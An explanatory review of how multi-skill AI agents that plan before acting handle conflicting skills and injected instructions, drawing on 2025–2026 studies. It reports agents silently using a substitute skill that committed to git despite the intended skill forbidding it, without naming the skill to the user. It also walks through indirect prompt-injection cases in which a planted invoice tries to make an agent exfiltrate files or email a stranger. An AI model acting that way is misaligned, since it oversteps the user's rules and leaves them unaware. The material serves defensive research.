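# Conflicting and injected instructions in multi-skill AI agents that plan before they act

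## What is a multi-skill agent, and what does planning first change?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions to carry out a task. A user types a request, and the model writes an action. A surrounding program, called the harness, performs the action and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next action. Most actions are calls to tools, which are functions for doing things such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email.

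A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts and files, that an agent loads to do one kind of job. *SkillBrowser* (2026) distinguishes skills from tools by how an agent uses them. The agent calls a tool, but it loads a skill into its context (the text the model has before it at a given moment), and the instructions then guide its later reasoning. For example, an email tool sends an email, while a skill for client correspondence contains instructions on which template to use, whom to copy in and which tool to send with.

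Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the Agent Skills format in October 2025 and opened it as a standard that December. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), several dozen products have since adopted it, including GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex, and community marketplaces carry hundreds of thousands of packages. *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how skills also accumulate on a single machine: a team commits skills to its shared repository, each developer keeps personal ones, plugins add more, and projects copy whole collections. Skills visible to the agent in the same session are called co-installed, and often nobody chose the combination. Two of them may contradict each other, one may carry an attacker's instructions, or several that look harmless may together produce a harmful sequence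 of actions. Many agents also write a plan before they act, so text from any of these skills can shape every later step.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the week's invoices and email the total to an accountant. The agent has three skills, each written by a different person. The invoice reader includes a script that extracts suppliers and amounts from PDF files, the report formatter sets out how a summary should look, and the mailer explains how to address and send a message. No author has seen the other two skills, and the user has probably read none of them in full.

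### How a skill loads

Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a directory with one required file, SKILL.md. The file starts with a header containing a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The body is ordinary prose, with no restrictions on format. The directory can also include folders of scripts, reference documents and templates.

The agent loads this material in stages, which is called progressive disclosure. At the start of a session, the harness copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing text that comes before the user's first message. Each skill's entry takes up about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). When a request seems to match a description, the model reads that skill's full SKILL.md, which should ideally be under 5,000 tokens. It uses other files in the directory only when the task needs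 them. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, when the agent runs a script, it receives only the output, so the code never enters the context.

Li and colleagues write the second stage as a function *r*(*q*, *mᵢ*), where *q* is the user's request and *mᵢ* is the metadata (name and description) of skill *i*. The agent loads the skill if *r* = 1 and doesn't if *r* = 0. The model itself determines *r* by reading the description and judging whether the skill is relevant. Because the skill's author wrote that description, the author has some influence over whether the skill loads, even before the model has read any of its body.

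In the invoice task, the session opens with descriptions of three skills in the system prompt. The request mentions invoices, so the model reads the invoice reader's SKILL.md. It then runs the script, whose code it never sees, and gets back a list of suppliers and amounts. Next it reads the report formatter's file, and later the mailer's.

Some details vary by product. Those of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, matter here because so much of the research uses it. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, once a skill loads, its body stays in the conversation for the rest of the session, so the report formatter's rules are still in the context when the agent turns to the email. An author can also embed a shell command in SKILL.md, which Claude Code runs and replaces with its output before the model reads the file. The header may also list allowed tools, but in Claude Code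 the list only waives the approval prompt for those tools. Every other tool remains callable, so a mailer that lists only an email tool is not confined to sending email. Li and colleagues add that Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read the field.

The most obvious reason to load skills in stages is that it uses fewer tokens. In *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills*, a report from the software company Workday, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid a random code in the body of each skill and asked an agent to return the code from the skill that fitted a request. They compared loading every skill in full with loading descriptions first, for libraries of 5 to 100 skills. With 50 skills and the largest model they tried, Qwen3-14B, staged loading used 81.7% fewer tokens and found the right skill in 72% of runs, against 13% with full loading. It took 15% longer in one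 comparison (2.01 seconds against 1.75), and it was worse at finding the skill in one of the twelve combinations of model and library size. The models were small and had room for only 32,000 tokens. Full loading failed at 100 skills because every run exceeded that limit, so that result has little bearing on larger systems. The token savings should carry over better, because they come from leaving most of the text unread.

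Staged loading also affects planning. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, observes that with staged loading, the agent decides at run time whether to read more of a skill. Nobody can list in advance which instructions will be in its context halfway through a task, because that depends on what the model has chosen to open by then.

### Deciding one step at a time, and planning first

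The most common way to run an agent goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. The model alternates between a thought, an action and an observation of what the action returned. In their notation the context at step *t* is

*cₜ* = (*o₁*, *a₁*, …, *oₜ₋₁*, *aₜ₋₁*, *oₜ*),

the whole record of observations *o* and actions *a* so far, and the model picks its next action with a policy π(*aₜ* | *cₜ*). A thought counts as an action that changes nothing in the outside world and merely adds text to the context. A ReAct agent can therefore plan, and Yao and colleagues list making and adjusting plans among the uses of thoughts. But the plan is one more piece of text in *cₜ*, and the model is free to depart from it at the next step.

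Interleaving has benefits. Yao and colleagues sampled 200 answers to multi-step factual questions, half from ReAct and half from the same model reasoning without lookups. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without lookups and none of ReAct's. Faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same step, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of those without lookups. The model, PaLM-540B, was superseded long ago and the rates are only of historical interest, but the reason for looking things up before deciding still applies.

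The danger in this formula is that if *oₜ* is the text of a supplier's invoice, that text helps determine *aₜ* and every action after it. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) mainly criticizes ReAct on the web for this, because an attacker's words arrive immediately before the model chooses its next action.

The alternative is to plan first. A planner, which is a model or one stage of a model's work, turns a request into an ordered list of steps. An executor, which can be a small, cheap model or ordinary code, carries them out. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) describe plans that range from a numbered list in plain language to a graph of which steps depend on which. They argue that planning first saves money, because the expensive planning model may run only once, and that it avoids the short-sightedness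 of an agent that considers only its next step. For the invoices, the plan might read: open this week's files, extract and add up the amounts, format the summary, email the total to the accountant.

### Three designs that go by similar names

A plan-then-act agent is any agent that makes a plan before acting. The term does not specify what can happen to the plan afterwards, and the agent's security depends mostly on that.

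In a fixed-plan agent, the plan cannot change once the agent starts reading untrusted content. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern "plan-then-execute". In the paper's example, an assistant must send today's schedule to the user's boss. Before it opens the calendar, it commits to two tool calls, one to read the calendar and one to email a fixed address. A hostile calendar entry can alter the body of the email, but it cannot add a third call.

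Del Rosario and colleagues use the same phrase, "plan-then-execute", for a wider family of agents. Some of their planners may replan, which means revising the plan based on what earlier steps returned. Suppose the script cannot parse one supplier's PDF. The executor reports the failure, and the planner reads the report and writes new steps. If the report quotes the PDF, the planner has now read text the supplier wrote. Their executor may also be a ReAct agent. The four-step plan then stays fixed, but the executor chooses its actions one at a time within the step "open this week's files", with the invoices in its context. Two papers on "plan-then-execute" can therefore describe agents with very different exposure to injected instructions.

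The third design is the coding agent that forms its plan as it reads skills. Bui (2026) describes an open-source example, OpenDev, in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*. OpenDev has a Plan Mode, in which it can read but not write, and a Normal Mode with full access. It reasons in an extended ReAct loop and loads skills only when it needs them. Read-only planning keeps the agent from damaging anything while it plans, but the files it reads can still influence the plan. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) argues that an agent that writes a high-level plan and then proceeds by ReAct still mixes planning with untrusted observations.

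Component names don't reliably show which design an agent has. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, notes that a system can plan dynamically without a part called a "planner". It looks instead at contingency, meaning whether the next plan depends on what the agent has just learned. In the invoice task, if something in an invoice can change which tool the agent calls next, the plan was not fixed, whatever the system diagram shows.

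### Why a model can take data for an instruction

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction. It is direct when the attacker is the user and types the instruction into the request, and indirect when the instruction is in content the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or an invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a task very similar to the invoice one, in which an agent looks for the month's invoices and emails them to an accounting department. In a naive version, one of the files could contain instructions to read other files and send their contents to an attacker.

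Databases had a similar weakness. A program that builds a query by pasting a customer's typed name into a command can end up executing whatever the customer typed. Parameterised queries solve this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never interprets the name as part of the command. Li and colleagues use this comparison to explain that skills lack such a separation. A SKILL.md body and the data the skill works on both reach the model as natural-language text in one context, and the model processes them in the same way. Developers can label text by source and train a model to give some labels more weight, but this is a learned preference that nothing enforces.

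Skills do not quite fit the definition of indirect injection. An invoice is not supposed to contain instructions to the agent, so any that appear are out of place. But a skill consists of instructions that the agent loads in order to follow, so the presence of commands does not distinguish a malicious skill from an honest one.

### Two measures

Experiments on these attacks mostly report two numbers, the attack success rate and utility. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. Studies define success quite differently. One may count an attempt as soon as the agent tries a forbidden call, while another may count it only if the data leaves the machine. Utility is the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completes correctly, and it may be measured with or without an attack under way.

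Suppose researchers run the invoice task 200 times, and one invoice contains a planted instruction to send a copy of the summary to a stranger. The stranger receives the summary in 30 runs, so the attack success rate is 15%. The accountant receives the correct total in 160 runs, so utility under attack is 80%. Some runs may count towards both measures, since an agent can serve both the user and the attacker. An agent that refuses every request scores zero on both, so a low attack success rate means little unless utility is also reported.

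Neither number helps much when non-malicious skills conflict. If the mailer's way of writing to accountants replaces the one the user wanted, there is no attack to measure and the email still goes out. Yan and colleagues therefore check separately whether a run kept the specific requirements the user had installed a skill for.

### Where other people's text reaches the invoice plan

The table follows the invoice task from the start of the session and marks each point where text written by someone other than the user can enter the context. The last column is for a fixed-plan agent, which finalizes its plan before it opens the first invoice.

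| Text | Who wrote it | When it enters the context | Before a fixed plan closes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and descriptions of all installed skills | The three authors, and the author of every other installed skill | Start of the session | Yes |
| Standing instruction files in the project, such as AGENTS.md | Anyone who can write to them, including an earlier skill | Start of the session | Yes |
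| Tool descriptions from an outside server | The server's operator | When the agent connects | Yes, if the planner sees them |
| Passages pasted into the request | Whoever wrote the passage | With the request | Yes |
| SKILL.md bodies, with the output of any embedded commands | The skill's author, and the sources the commands read | When the model chooses the skill | Only if the planner reads skills first |
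| Reference files and templates | The skill's author | When the task needs them | Only if the planner reads them first |
| Web pages that a skill fetches | The site's owner | When the agent follows that instruction | Usually not |
| The invoices, and script output drawn from them | The suppliers, and the script's author | When the agent opens the files | No |
| Error messages and replies from the mail server | The server's operator, or the sender of a reply | After a step runs | No |

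A ReAct agent is exposed to every row of the table for as long as the task lasts. A coding agent that reads skills as it works is, in practice, exposed in the same way. A planner that is allowed to replan is exposed to the lower rows whenever it receives a result.

SKILL.md and its reference files are hard to fit into the fixed-plan design, which assumes that the planner works only from trusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' assistant can meet that assumption because the user's one-sentence request gives it enough to plan from. A multi-skill agent often has to read its skills to learn what the steps are. If it reads the three SKILL.md files before it plans, text written by three strangers goes into a plan that the agent then follows. If it reads them later, it has to plan from descriptions of a few hundred characters, and it sees the detailed instructions too late to change the plan.

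## What happens when two honest skills give different instructions?

Suppose the invoice agent has two mailers. The user's company wrote one, and its SKILL.md says to save every message as a draft for a person to approve. The other came with a copied collection of skills and says to send messages at once. Neither author means any harm. If the agent opens only the collection's mailer, the accountant still gets the right total, but the email goes out without the approval the company requires.

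Yan and colleagues call it substitution when the agent uses a similar skill in place of the one the user installed for the job. In interference, the agent uses the intended skill, but another skill changes the result, perhaps because the agent has read both skills and mixes their rules. Better skill selection can prevent substitution, but it can't help with interference once both sets of instructions are in the context.

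One pair of runs from their study shows substitution. A project had a skill called checkpoint, which forbade any change to the state of git, the program that records versions of code. With only that skill installed, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved a handoff note and left git unchanged. The researchers then added a similar skill called checkpoint-2 and repeated the request. This time the model used checkpoint-2, committed the work to git as a new version and did not name any skill in its reply. Both runs completed the task, so a benchmark that checks only completion would pass both.

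### How often one skill replaces another

To find out how common such pairs are, Yan and colleagues reconstructed the skills that Claude Code would load in 20,947 public code repositories. They estimate that 23.5% of installed skills do the same job as another skill in the same repository. In projects that had copied a whole collection, the figure was 37%. Public repositories seldom include a developer's personal skills or plugins, so the real overlap is probably greater.

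They then ran 312 pairs in Claude Code with three models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5. Each pair had one request that did not name a skill. The agent received the request with the intended skill alone, with the similar skill alone, with both, and with the intended skill plus an unrelated one. With the follow-up experiments, this came to 6,368 runs.

The researchers measured whether a run still did what the user had installed the skill to do. Before any run, they had a language model list each skill's "core functions", which are requirements in the skill's text that a competent model would not meet without the skill and that someone can check in the output. Fidelity is the share of the first three applicable core functions that a run fulfils. A core function is exclusive if the other skill does not require it, and 73% of them were exclusive.

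Adding a similar skill reduced use of the intended skill by 19.9 percentage points, while adding an unrelated skill reduced it by 5.9 points. Task completion did not fall. Fidelity fell by 2.6 points overall and by 5.6 points on core functions that only one skill specified, but it did not change on functions that both skills specified.

Substitution explains about 12 of the 19.9 points, because agents with a similar skill present used only that skill in 12.1% of runs. The rest comes from an increase in runs where agents opened no skill at all. These made up 30.3% of runs when the intended skill was the only one available and 38.0% when a similar skill was present. Adding an unrelated skill instead raised the share to 36.0%, so most of this increase has little to do with similarity.

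The average loss of fidelity is small partly because even replacing the intended skill with the similar one in every run would have lowered fidelity by only 11 percentage points. Agents with only the intended skill fulfilled 57.3% of its core functions, and agents with only the similar skill fulfilled 46.3% of them. An average is also a poor measure for a rule like checkpoint's ban on git changes, where a single breach may be exactly what the user wanted to avoid.

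Users would rarely find out that the similar skill had replaced the intended one. In the final replies from the 113 runs where this happened, the agent named the skill only once (0.9%) and never mentioned another suitable skill or asked the user to choose.

A smaller check on OpenAI's Codex, with three other models and 193 pairs, found nearly the same drop in use (18.2 points, against 20.1 for those pairs in Claude Code), so the effect isn't peculiar to one product. The numbers carry over to ordinary use only to a limited extent, because the researchers raised Claude Code's cap on the space for skill descriptions. Under the normal cap, 95.8% of the lists shown to Opus 5 would have lost at least one of the two descriptions. Ordinary users' agents may therefore be choosing with less information than the agents in the experiment had.

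### Skills with the same name

When two skills share a name, the harness may choose between them before the model sees either. In Claude Code, a skill in the user's personal directory hides the project's skill, and one that an organisation manages centrally hides both. A plugin's skill stays visible alongside the project's because its name starts with the plugin's name, as Anthropic's plugin documentation explains.

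When a project skill and a personal skill share a name, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI use the project's copy, while Codex lists both. The format's implementation guide, Agent Skills' *adding skills support*, describes giving the project's copy priority as the universal convention, but Claude Code gives priority to the personal copy. A team that ships a skill with its project therefore can't be sure that every member's agent will run it. Yan and colleagues cite a public bug report from a developer who asked for a project's self-improvement skill. The agent ran a personal skill with the same name, which started working on a different repository, and the developer noticed the mistake only from the output.

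They tested these rules on 81 pairs with matching names. When the similar skill was in the personal directory, the project's skill disappeared from every list, and its use fell by 35.0 points. Its files remained on disk, and models still read them in 29.2% of runs, so the override is incomplete as well as invisible. When the similar skill was in a plugin, agents used the project's skill in 58.0% of runs and the plugin's in 2.9%. Use of the project's skill fell by 6.2 points in this case, compared with 16.9 points when both skills were in the project.

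Reversing the listing order changed use of the intended skill by only 0.6 points, well within the margin of error, although earlier studies had found that models choosing among equivalent tools favour those listed first. Claude Code sorts skills by name, so the researchers had to add a character to the similar skill's name to move it. The extra character raised use of the intended skill by 4.4 points. A plugin's prefix may similarly make models less likely to choose a skill, though the experiment did not isolate its effect.

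### A guard at the first read

The agent usually commits to a skill early. In 97% of the runs that opened the similar skill first, the agent did so before changing any file. Yan and colleagues measured the effect of this first choice in 79 combinations of skill pair and model where reordering the list changed which skill the model opened first. Opening the similar skill first lowered fidelity on the intended skill's exclusive core functions by 9.4 points. The loss was 22.1 points for Haiku 4.5 and zero for Opus 5, which often read both skills.

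The researchers therefore tried intervening at that point with a Claude Code hook, a small program that inspects a tool call before it happens and can block it. The hook blocked the agent's first attempt to read the similar skill and returned an instruction to use the intended one, without mentioning any of that skill's requirements. They tested 187 combinations in which the model had earlier opened the similar skill first, running each with and without the hook.

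The model switched to the intended skill after 96% of refusals. Fidelity on exclusive core functions rose by 9.1 points across all runs, and by 17.8 points where the model tried to open the similar skill both with and without the hook. Redirected runs did as well as runs that had opened the intended skill unprompted, and task completion did not fall. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of first reads because the researchers controlled whether the hook was present.

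The hook needs information about which skills compete and which one the user wants. It had this information in the experiment, but on a real machine someone would have to supply it, and two skills may compete only for certain requests. Blocking a skill also loses everything it could have contributed.

### Larger libraries

The same selection problem grows with the number of skills. In *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, Song and Wei (2026) used tasks whose accompanying skills each raised the pass rate by at least four percentage points. They gave the agent only those skills at first, then libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills that included them. The study covered 38 task-model combinations, using Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6.

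In *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, the average pass rate fell by 8, 14 and 21 percentage points as the library grew. The "up to 21%" in the abstract is the average loss over all 38 combinations at the largest library size, not the worst case. At that size, Haiku 4.5 lost 26 points and Sonnet 4.6 lost 15.

Song and Wei divide the drop into two parts. Each run falls into one of three classes *e*: the agent opened no skill, opened only helpful ones, or opened at least one unhelpful one. Let π*ₑ* be the share of runs in a class and ρ*ₑ* the pass rate within it, with a star for the small library. Then

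Δ = Σ π\**ₑ*(ρ\**ₑ* − ρ*ₑ*) + Σ (π\**ₑ* − π*ₑ*)ρ*ₑ*.

The left-hand sum is the damage from a longer context when the agent's choices stay the same. The right-hand sum is the damage from changed choices, which they call skill shadowing. At 202 skills, changed choices accounted for 14 of the 21 points (95% interval 6 to 26). The longer context accounted for the other 7, but its interval, −13 to 25, includes zero.

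In the runs behind the 14-point drop, agents opened no skill more often than they opened an unhelpful one. The share of runs that opened no skill rose from 12.0% to 38.5%, while the share that opened any unhelpful skill reached only 8.9%. With 202 skills, Haiku 4.5 opened none in 65.9% of runs, while Sonnet 4.6 seldom opened none but opened an unhelpful one in 14.0%. For Sonnet, changes in skill selection explain 4 of the 15 points lost, and neither those 4 points nor the remainder is distinguishable from zero. The evidence that selection causes most of the loss therefore comes mainly from Haiku, the weaker model.

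*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review of skill evaluations, adds that this is a conditional case study, since the tasks were chosen because their skills helped. The case study shows how much a large library can reduce the benefit of helpful skills, but it doesn't estimate what happens in a typical library.

Other experiments also found that agents tend to skip skills. In *Skill-Use* (2026), most of the decline occurred when the library grew from one skill to ten, and at larger sizes most failures were runs in which the model opened no skills. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) likewise found that loading the wrong skill was too rare to explain the decline. Hiding the descriptions of irrelevant skills largely restored loading. Asking the agent to plan its use of skills, with every description still visible, worked less well than preselecting a few skills for it. Planning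 first is therefore not enough by itself, because the planner still sees the full list. However, preselection can leave out a skill that the task needs later.

### When the agent reads both skills

Interference is harder to study in ordinary agents because they often open only one skill or none. In *One Skill Takes Over*, Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026) removed that choice by placing both skill files in the system prompt and instructing the model to follow every applicable rule in both. They wrote 16 pairs of skills, each pair for one kind of text, such as a bug report or an SQL query. Each skill has six rules that a program can check and a worked example that follows those rules.

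The paper's pair of skills for writing commit messages, which describe changes to code, shows four ways that rules can relate. One skill requires the subject line to start with a label such as "feat:", and the other requires it to start with a ticket number, so these rules contradict each other. Both skills share a rule requiring a line that says whether the change was tested. Each also requires a particular line at the end, and a writer can satisfy both by arranging the closing lines carefully; the paper calls such rules entangled. The remaining three rules in each skill are exclusive to that skill. For example, one skill requires a line on risk and the other requires a line on how to undo the change, and a message can include both.

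The researchers tested seven models, from small open ones to Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1. When a skill was loaded alone, the models followed 93 to 99% of its rules. When a second skill for the same job was loaded with it, every model followed 61 to 62%. Adding a skill for a different job made no difference. The contradiction between the two skills explains little of this drop, because compliance still fell by 28 to 35 percentage points on the five rules per skill that could always be followed.

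Models rarely blended the two skills. In 45 to 78% of outputs they followed all the exclusive rules of one skill and none of the other's, a pattern the paper calls takeover. Load order often determined which skill the model followed, unlike the listing order in Claude Code. GPT-4.1 followed the skill loaded first in 77% of takeovers, and Phi-4-mini did so in 3%.

The worked examples caused most of the takeovers, in which one skill's instructions override the other's. Each example shows a finished text that follows only one skill, and the models copied its format. When only one skill kept its example, the output followed that skill in 67 to 93% of takeovers on most models. When both files ended with the same new example, which followed both skills, the takeover rate fell to between 1 and 15%, even though the files remained separate.

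Added instructions helped less. Developers train models to rank some sources of instructions above others, but these two skill files had equal rank. When told which skill had priority, the models followed only 62 to 71% of the rules that a single output could satisfy, compared with 60% for following one skill alone. Telling them to apply both skills raised the two strongest models to 88 and 89%, but only about a fifth of their outputs followed all of those rules.

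These tests involve short texts and purpose-built skills, and none of the seven models is at the current frontier. Real skills seem to interfere less. Razmara and colleagues reanalysed Yan and colleagues' published runs and found that agents which used both skills met the intended skill's exclusive requirements about 8 points less often than with that skill alone. Nobody assigned those agents to read both, so the comparison is only suggestive.

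Skills can also interfere through their scripts, even when their instructions don't conflict. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library in which 40 skills include a helper file with the same name, `_common.py`. If one Python process loads two of those skills, it uses whichever helper it imported first and reports no error. Some of the library's skills also need incompatible versions of the same software. The maintainers give each skill its own environment and test it in a separate process.

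### Merging two skills into one

Blocking one skill protects the other, but merging them into one file can keep most of both. In *One Skill Takes Over*, a merge starts with choosing the primary skill. The ideal merged file keeps all six of the primary skill's rules and adds the other skill's three exclusive rules and its entangled rule. The shared rule appears once, and the only requirement lost is the other skill's side of the contradiction. For the commit message, the subject starts with "feat:" and the ticket number moves to a reference line near the end.

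Claude Opus 5.5 came close to this ideal. Models reading its merged files followed 96 to 99% of the achievable rules, and 68 to 94% of outputs were fully correct. Opus also replaced the two original examples with a new one, placed at the end of the file, that followed both skills. That example accounted for much of the benefit, especially for small models. Adding the old examples to a plain list of both skills' rules brought takeover back to between 32 and 55%.

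Weaker models made poorer merges. When each of the seven models wrote its own merged file from a plain request, it then followed 71 to 95% of the achievable rules. The models' new examples often broke some of the rules, and a faulty example helped little or not at all.

*SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits each skill into single instructions and records when each one applies. It then labels pairs of instructions that may interact and chooses a remedy based on the label. To measure how much each kind of interaction hurts performance, the researchers left it unresolved and had a model solve 164 short programming tasks. With a single skill, the model solved 82.3% of them.

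| Label | What it means | In the invoice task | Remedy | Tasks solved if unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard conflict | Two actions are incompatible at the same point | Send at once; save as a draft | State when each applies, or which has priority | 71.6% |
| Soft conflict | Two preferences compete without contradicting each other | Keep the email short; explain every figure | Write one instruction that violates neither | 77.6% |
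| Redundancy | Two instructions ask for the same thing | Both mailers say to check the address | Keep the more specific wording | 75.8% |
| All three together | | | | 63.1% |

Hard conflicts did the most harm, as one would expect. Redundancy did more harm than soft conflict, which is more surprising because repeated instructions don't contradict each other. Razmara and colleagues found something similar. After they removed the examples and every interacting rule from their skills, four of six models still followed both skills in full much less often than their results with each skill alone would suggest. Checking only for contradictions would therefore miss some of the harm.

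Recording when each instruction applies prevents false alarms about conflicts. For example, one spreadsheet skill recommends a particular software library for editing, and another allows only Python's built-in functions for auditing. These instructions are compatible because they govern different phases of the work. In an audit of 300 pairs of instructions that people had labelled, comparing every possible pair found 55 of the 60 real conflicts but raised 24 false alarms, while comparing only selected pairs found 50 and raised 9. The selective method also gave better results on spreadsheet tasks (48.8% against 45.7%), probably because resolving a false conflict alters instructions that were fine.

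On benchmarks of spreadsheet, web and software work, SkillFusion's merged skills scored 4.8, 4.0 and 3.8 points higher than merges that a model wrote, criticised and revised freely. Razmara and colleagues' step-by-step merge also labels pairs of rules, but it did no better than a plain request to merge for any of the seven models, and much worse for some. Only Claude Opus 5.5 labelled all 48 interacting pairs correctly, and even its step-by-step and plain merges scored within two points of each other. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Huang and colleagues count completed tasks and recheck doubtful labels, while Razmara and colleagues count rules followed and don't recheck labels. But both sets of results suggest that wrong labels do harm, so the case for labelling depends on how accurately the merging model labels.

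Merging is not always the best choice. On the software benchmark, picking the best single skill for each task with hindsight still beat SkillFusion's merged skill. In a hard conflict, a merge can only record a decision about which rule to follow. The two mailers' rules on tone and layout can be combined, but an email can't be both sent immediately and held for approval, and neither file establishes whether the company's rule outranks the collection's.

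## How does a model decide which instruction to obey?

Developers train models to rank instructions by the channel through which they arrive. The harness sends the model its context as a series of messages, each tagged with a role. A system message carries the standing rules, a user message carries the request, and a tool message carries whatever a tool returned. In the basic ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, system text outranks user text and user text outranks tool text. If the two mailers' files arrive through the same channel, they have the same rank.

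*IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes deciding which instruction to obey from ordinary instruction following, which concerns only whether a model does what one instruction requires. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states the rule for any number of levels, from *L₀* at the top to *Lₖ₋₁* at the bottom. Given one instruction at *Lᵢ* and another at *Lⱼ*, where *i* < *j*, the model follows both if they are compatible and only the one at *Lᵢ* if they conflict. With five levels, the model has ten pairs of levels to learn. The rule does not cover *i* = *j*, which is the case of two skills with equal rank.

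### Teaching a model to rank

The idea of ranking instructions dates from 2024, when Wallace, Xiao and colleagues argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models gave a developer's rules no more weight than a stranger's text. They divided lower-ranked instructions into those that fit the higher-ranked ones and those that did not. If a developer has set up a car sales assistant, for example, a user's request to speak Spanish fits, but a request to sell a car for a dollar does not. To teach the model to follow instructions that fit, they split compound requests into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and rewarded the model for answering the whole request. For instructions that did not fit, they trained the model to answer as though it had never seen them.

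After GPT-3.5 Turbo received this training, its defence against system prompt extraction improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training did not include them. The model also refused some harmless requests.

Wallace and colleagues assumed that the model should ignore every instruction it finds in web pages and tool results. That is sensible for an invoice but not for a skill, whose text also arrives as tool output if the agent opens SKILL.md with a file-reading tool. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) argues that whether a message is an instruction or data depends on the context. On this view, a user who asks for the mailer skill gives that skill's file some of the user's authority, but it remains unclear whether that authority covers a rule about sending without approval. A harness could instead deliver skills under a more privileged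 role. The risk, according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), is that models learn to give more influence to text with a privileged tag, regardless of who wrote it.

OpenAI now trains its models to prioritise instructions in the order system, developer, user and tool, according to its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026). The accompanying paper, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), describes reinforcement learning exercises, in which a model receives rewards for correct behaviour. In a typical exercise, a high-ranked message permits only "yes" or "no", and a lower-ranked message is meant to elicit a different answer. The exercises are deliberately easy, so that a model fails because it chose the wrong instruction and not because it lacked skill. A short program grades them, because a model acting as judge can be wrong.

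This training raised GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. In OpenAI's internal tests, its score on conflicts between developer and user instructions rose from 83% to 95%, but its score on conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 86%. The model's win rate in chat against an older model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%.

### More sources than ranks

Even a model that follows the four levels perfectly cannot rank the company's mailer above the collection's. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a few fixed roles cannot express the differences in trust that an agent encounters. A coding agent may receive guidelines from system prompts, skills and tool descriptions, and SKILL-INJECT, a benchmark of attacks through skill files, shows that no rank separates a first-party skill from a third-party one.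 Zhang, Li and colleagues propose that the harness tag each instruction with a number and that the instruction with the lowest number take priority in a conflict.

To test whether models can use such tags, the researchers built 853 tasks. About half are short programming problems, each with 12 style instructions on four topics, such as indentation or naming. For example, one instruction may require indenting with two spaces, another with four and another with a tab. Only instructions on the same topic can conflict. The researchers assigned priorities at random and shuffled the instructions, so models could not infer priority from position. The remaining tasks came from the prompts of 46 real agents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote conflicting versions of some requirements, and people checked their quality. All the conflicts in a task are within one message, and none is presented as an attack.

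The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. A model passes a task only if it satisfies every winning instruction and, in programming tasks, its code also works. A model can therefore fail most tasks even if it usually follows the right instruction. The agent tasks average about 13 requirements, so a model that met each requirement 93% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 39% of those tasks. Stronger models have appeared since the study came out in April 2026.

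In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of levels in the programming tasks while keeping the number of winning instructions constant. Every model was less accurate on the 12-level version than on the 6-level version, with drops ranging from 6.8 points for Qwen3.5-9B to 24.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the number of conflicts also rose, from none in the 6-level version to 4 in the 8-level version and up to 11 in the 12-level version. The experiment shows that models do worse with a larger set of ranked, conflicting instructions, but not how much of the drop comes from the added levels and how much from the added conflicts.

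GPT-5.4 rose from 15.5% on the programming tasks with no reasoning to 60.9% at high reasoning effort. But the models' results depended on more than the order the tags gave. When the researchers replaced the ranks with scores where the highest wins, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost about 8 points. Small changes to the scores that kept their order changed the result on at least 8% of tasks for five of six models.

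### Position, role and label

Unlike a tool result, a system prompt usually comes first, has the system role, and may have a label that presents it as policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these cues by keeping the text of each instruction fixed and changing only how it reached the model. Their 1,080 scenarios each contain up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together, such as five ways to capitalise the same field name. They tested 14 open-weight models, most of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations and nearly 1.9 million replies.

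The table gives the range across configurations in each model family. It counts only replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

| Which instruction won | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first of two, in the same message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| The first of two, in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| A policy placed first in the system message, against a later instruction | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

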